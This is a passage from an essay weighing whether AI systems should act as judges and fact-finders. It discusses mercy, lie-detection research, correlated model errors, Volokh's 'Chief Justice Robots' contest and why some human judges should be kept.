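Chakravarti adds that jurors take responsibility for the punishment that follows their verdict. She draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who distinguishes calculation from judgment. He says judgment requires people to work out how their ethical ideals apply to a particular situation and to take other people's views of it seriously.

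Her opening example is *Mercy*, a 2026 film about a court run by an AI judge. The accused has a "guilt score" of 97.5 per cent and must lower it to 92 per cent to stay alive. The example proves less than it seems to, because much of what is wrong with this court is that the accused has to prove his innocence, which would be just as unfair before a human judge.

Jurors are also hard to hold responsible in any ordinary sense. They give no reasons, and nobody can punish them for a foolish verdict. The official who buys an AI system at least has to defend it in public, but she decides only that the system is good enough in general. If it then convicts Reed, no person has considered the evidence and concluded that he should go to prison. That is a loss, even if jurors feel the burden less deeply than Chakravarti hopes.

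Human judges and juries can also show mercy. Huq thinks this is a weak basis for a right to a human decision-maker, because mercy is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. But a defendant who is not entitled to mercy can still be entitled to a judge who is able to show it. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down automatic death sentences for first-degree murder, partly because they left no room to consider the offender's character or the circumstances of the crime.

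A state could program a machine to be lenient, say to first offenders with young children, but this would be another rule, with exceptions the state had thought of in advance. A human judge can respond to a circumstance that nobody foresaw. But she can also reserve mercy for people she likes, and the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment seem to have let sympathy affect a question of law. Mercy is harder to defend in civil cases because someone else usually bears the loss, as a landlord does when a judge excuses a tenant's late rent.

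### Telling who is lying

Lawyers often defend live testimony before a human fact-finder as a way to tell who is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined studies of nearly 25,000 people. On average, participants told truths from lies correctly 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and experts did no better than anyone else. Participants recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies.

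Most of these studies used short statements by people with little to lose, and participants had nothing to check the statements against. Jurors hear cross-examination and can compare what Reed's sister says with her phone records. The 54 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often juries get the facts right, but it suggests that a witness's face and manner add little, which weakens a common reason for preferring human fact-finders and for deferring to them on appeal.

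A machine that could reliably detect lies would reverse this argument, but courts might still refuse to use it. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a military rule that excluded polygraph evidence, and four justices added that the jury is supposed to be the lie detector in a criminal trial. If a machine detected lies better than jurors do, judges who shared that view would have to defend the jury's role on some ground other than accuracy.

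### Law that stops changing

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman warn that AI judges would, over time, lead courts to value standard answers more and moral discretion in individual cases less. Like the forecasting systems, an AI judge might also keep repeating outdated decisions.

*MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) shows what could be lost without human judges. Donald MacPherson was hurt when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and at the time a manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to its direct customers. New York's highest court ruled for him anyway, and other states gradually followed. An AI system trained on earlier cases would probably have ruled for Buick.

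Some lawyers would see a fixed law as an advantage. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new country in 2030 where elected legislators write the laws and a language model called "Judge.AI" applies them. The model can also give advisory opinions, so people could learn how it would rule before they act. He argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the ordinary meaning of a statute's words, have to welcome such a system.

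Kieffaber's challenge to textualists is fair, but a legislature cannot settle every question in advance. Huq notes that statutes are often ambiguous because the legislators had no particular intention on the point. Whoever resolves the ambiguity makes law, and in Kieffaber's country the model would do that. Huq's reply to the worry that the law would become fixed is that a country could keep the power to revise it without having a human decide every case. Human judges on the highest court might be enough.

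None of this does much to justify using human fact-finders, because a verdict that a defendant robbed a shop sets no precedent. The exception is when the fact-finder applies a standard such as reasonable care, since jurors' ideas of what is reasonable change as society does.

### One mistake in every court

If a single model decided cases across a whole country, its mistakes would no longer be independent. If 1,000 tenants raise the same defence and one judge in ten misunderstands it, about 100 tenants will wrongly lose. If one model decides all the cases and has a 10 per cent chance of misunderstanding the defence, the expected number is still 100, but either no tenants wrongly lose or all 1,000 do.

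Appeals would also be less useful. Let *e* be the chance that one judge gets a case wrong. If three judges make their mistakes independently and the majority wins, the chance that the panel is wrong is:

3*e*² − 2*e*³

When *e* is 10 per cent, the panel is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for three copies of the same model that always agreed.

Using different models would help, but perhaps not enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, so better systems might not solve this problem.

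Human judges share mistakes too, since they attend similar law schools and read the same precedents. One advantage of a shared machine error is that a developer can correct it once for all future cases, and a court could search its records for everyone affected, but someone has to notice the error first.

Using one model would not even guarantee consistency. Carissa Chen, a doctoral student at Harvard, sent more than 800,000 queries about the meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models. Harvard Law School reports that the answers changed over time and when she added irrelevant remarks, such as a claim that red is the best colour in the world.

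### Volokh's contest

Eugene Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) makes the best case for AI judges. Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, starts with AI courtroom interpreters and moves on to AI that writes briefs, drafts opinions on a judge's instructions and proposes results. He argues that if an AI's opinions regularly beat those of human judges in writing competitions, we should in principle accept it as a judge, provided that it is well protected against hacking. Human evaluators would choose the more persuasive opinion, because lawyers often cannot agree on which decision is correct.

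The argument is powerful because it compares AI with the judges we have, who are sometimes tired, biased or wrong. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) reports his view that it would be hard to justify preferring judges whose work is demonstrably worse. The argument also avoids the question of whether a machine understands anything.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, thinks that question is unavoidable. Even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. It might rule for a tenant because her brief resembles those of tenants who won. The ruling would be correct, but the fact that she paid her rent may have played no part in it. Volokh's supporters can reply, as critics of Posner might, that human judges' written reasons may not be their real ones either.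 That is true, but it is a reason to check human judges more closely and does not show that reasons are unimportant.

A more practical weakness of the contest is that, as in the Pakistani trial, evaluators who see only the opinions cannot check disputed facts, so a model could win with a well-written opinion that blamed the wrong man. To extend Volokh's argument to fact-finding, researchers would have to stage events, as psychologists did with the thefts they used to test mock jurors, and see whether AI or people more often worked out what had happened. If AI repeatedly did better under conditions close to a real trial, accuracy would no longer be a reason to prefer human fact-finders.

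His condition about hacking is also hard to meet, because tampering with a shared model could affect every court that uses it, while bribing a judge corrupts only that judge's cases.

### Where a human is needed

Better AI systems could overcome the objections based on accuracy and lie detection, and probably much of the concern about being heard. Few other objections apply to the building subcontractor's $50,000 claim if both firms freely agree to an AI decision. The arbitration service would still have to prove its accuracy, which it has not done.

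Reed's trial is different because the arguments from role-reversal and mercy apply most strongly to criminal cases, and they would hold however accurate AI became. These arguments also allow AI to help Reed. A system that found an alibi his lawyer had missed could lead to a new trial without deciding anything itself.

Responsibility is the only argument for having a human decide that applies to every court case. Even an €80 fine lets the state take someone's money by force, and a person who has considered the case should be able to answer for that. But a human does not have to make the first decision on every fine. It is enough if a judge with full power over both facts and law must decide the case again whenever someone asks, and asking is cheap and easy.

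The worries about fixed law and shared mistakes concern the court system as a whole, so they do not give any particular litigant a right to a human judge. They do justify keeping human judges on the highest courts and assigning a random share of ordinary cases to human judges, even when nobody has asked for one, so that someone has a chance to notice the machine's mistakes.
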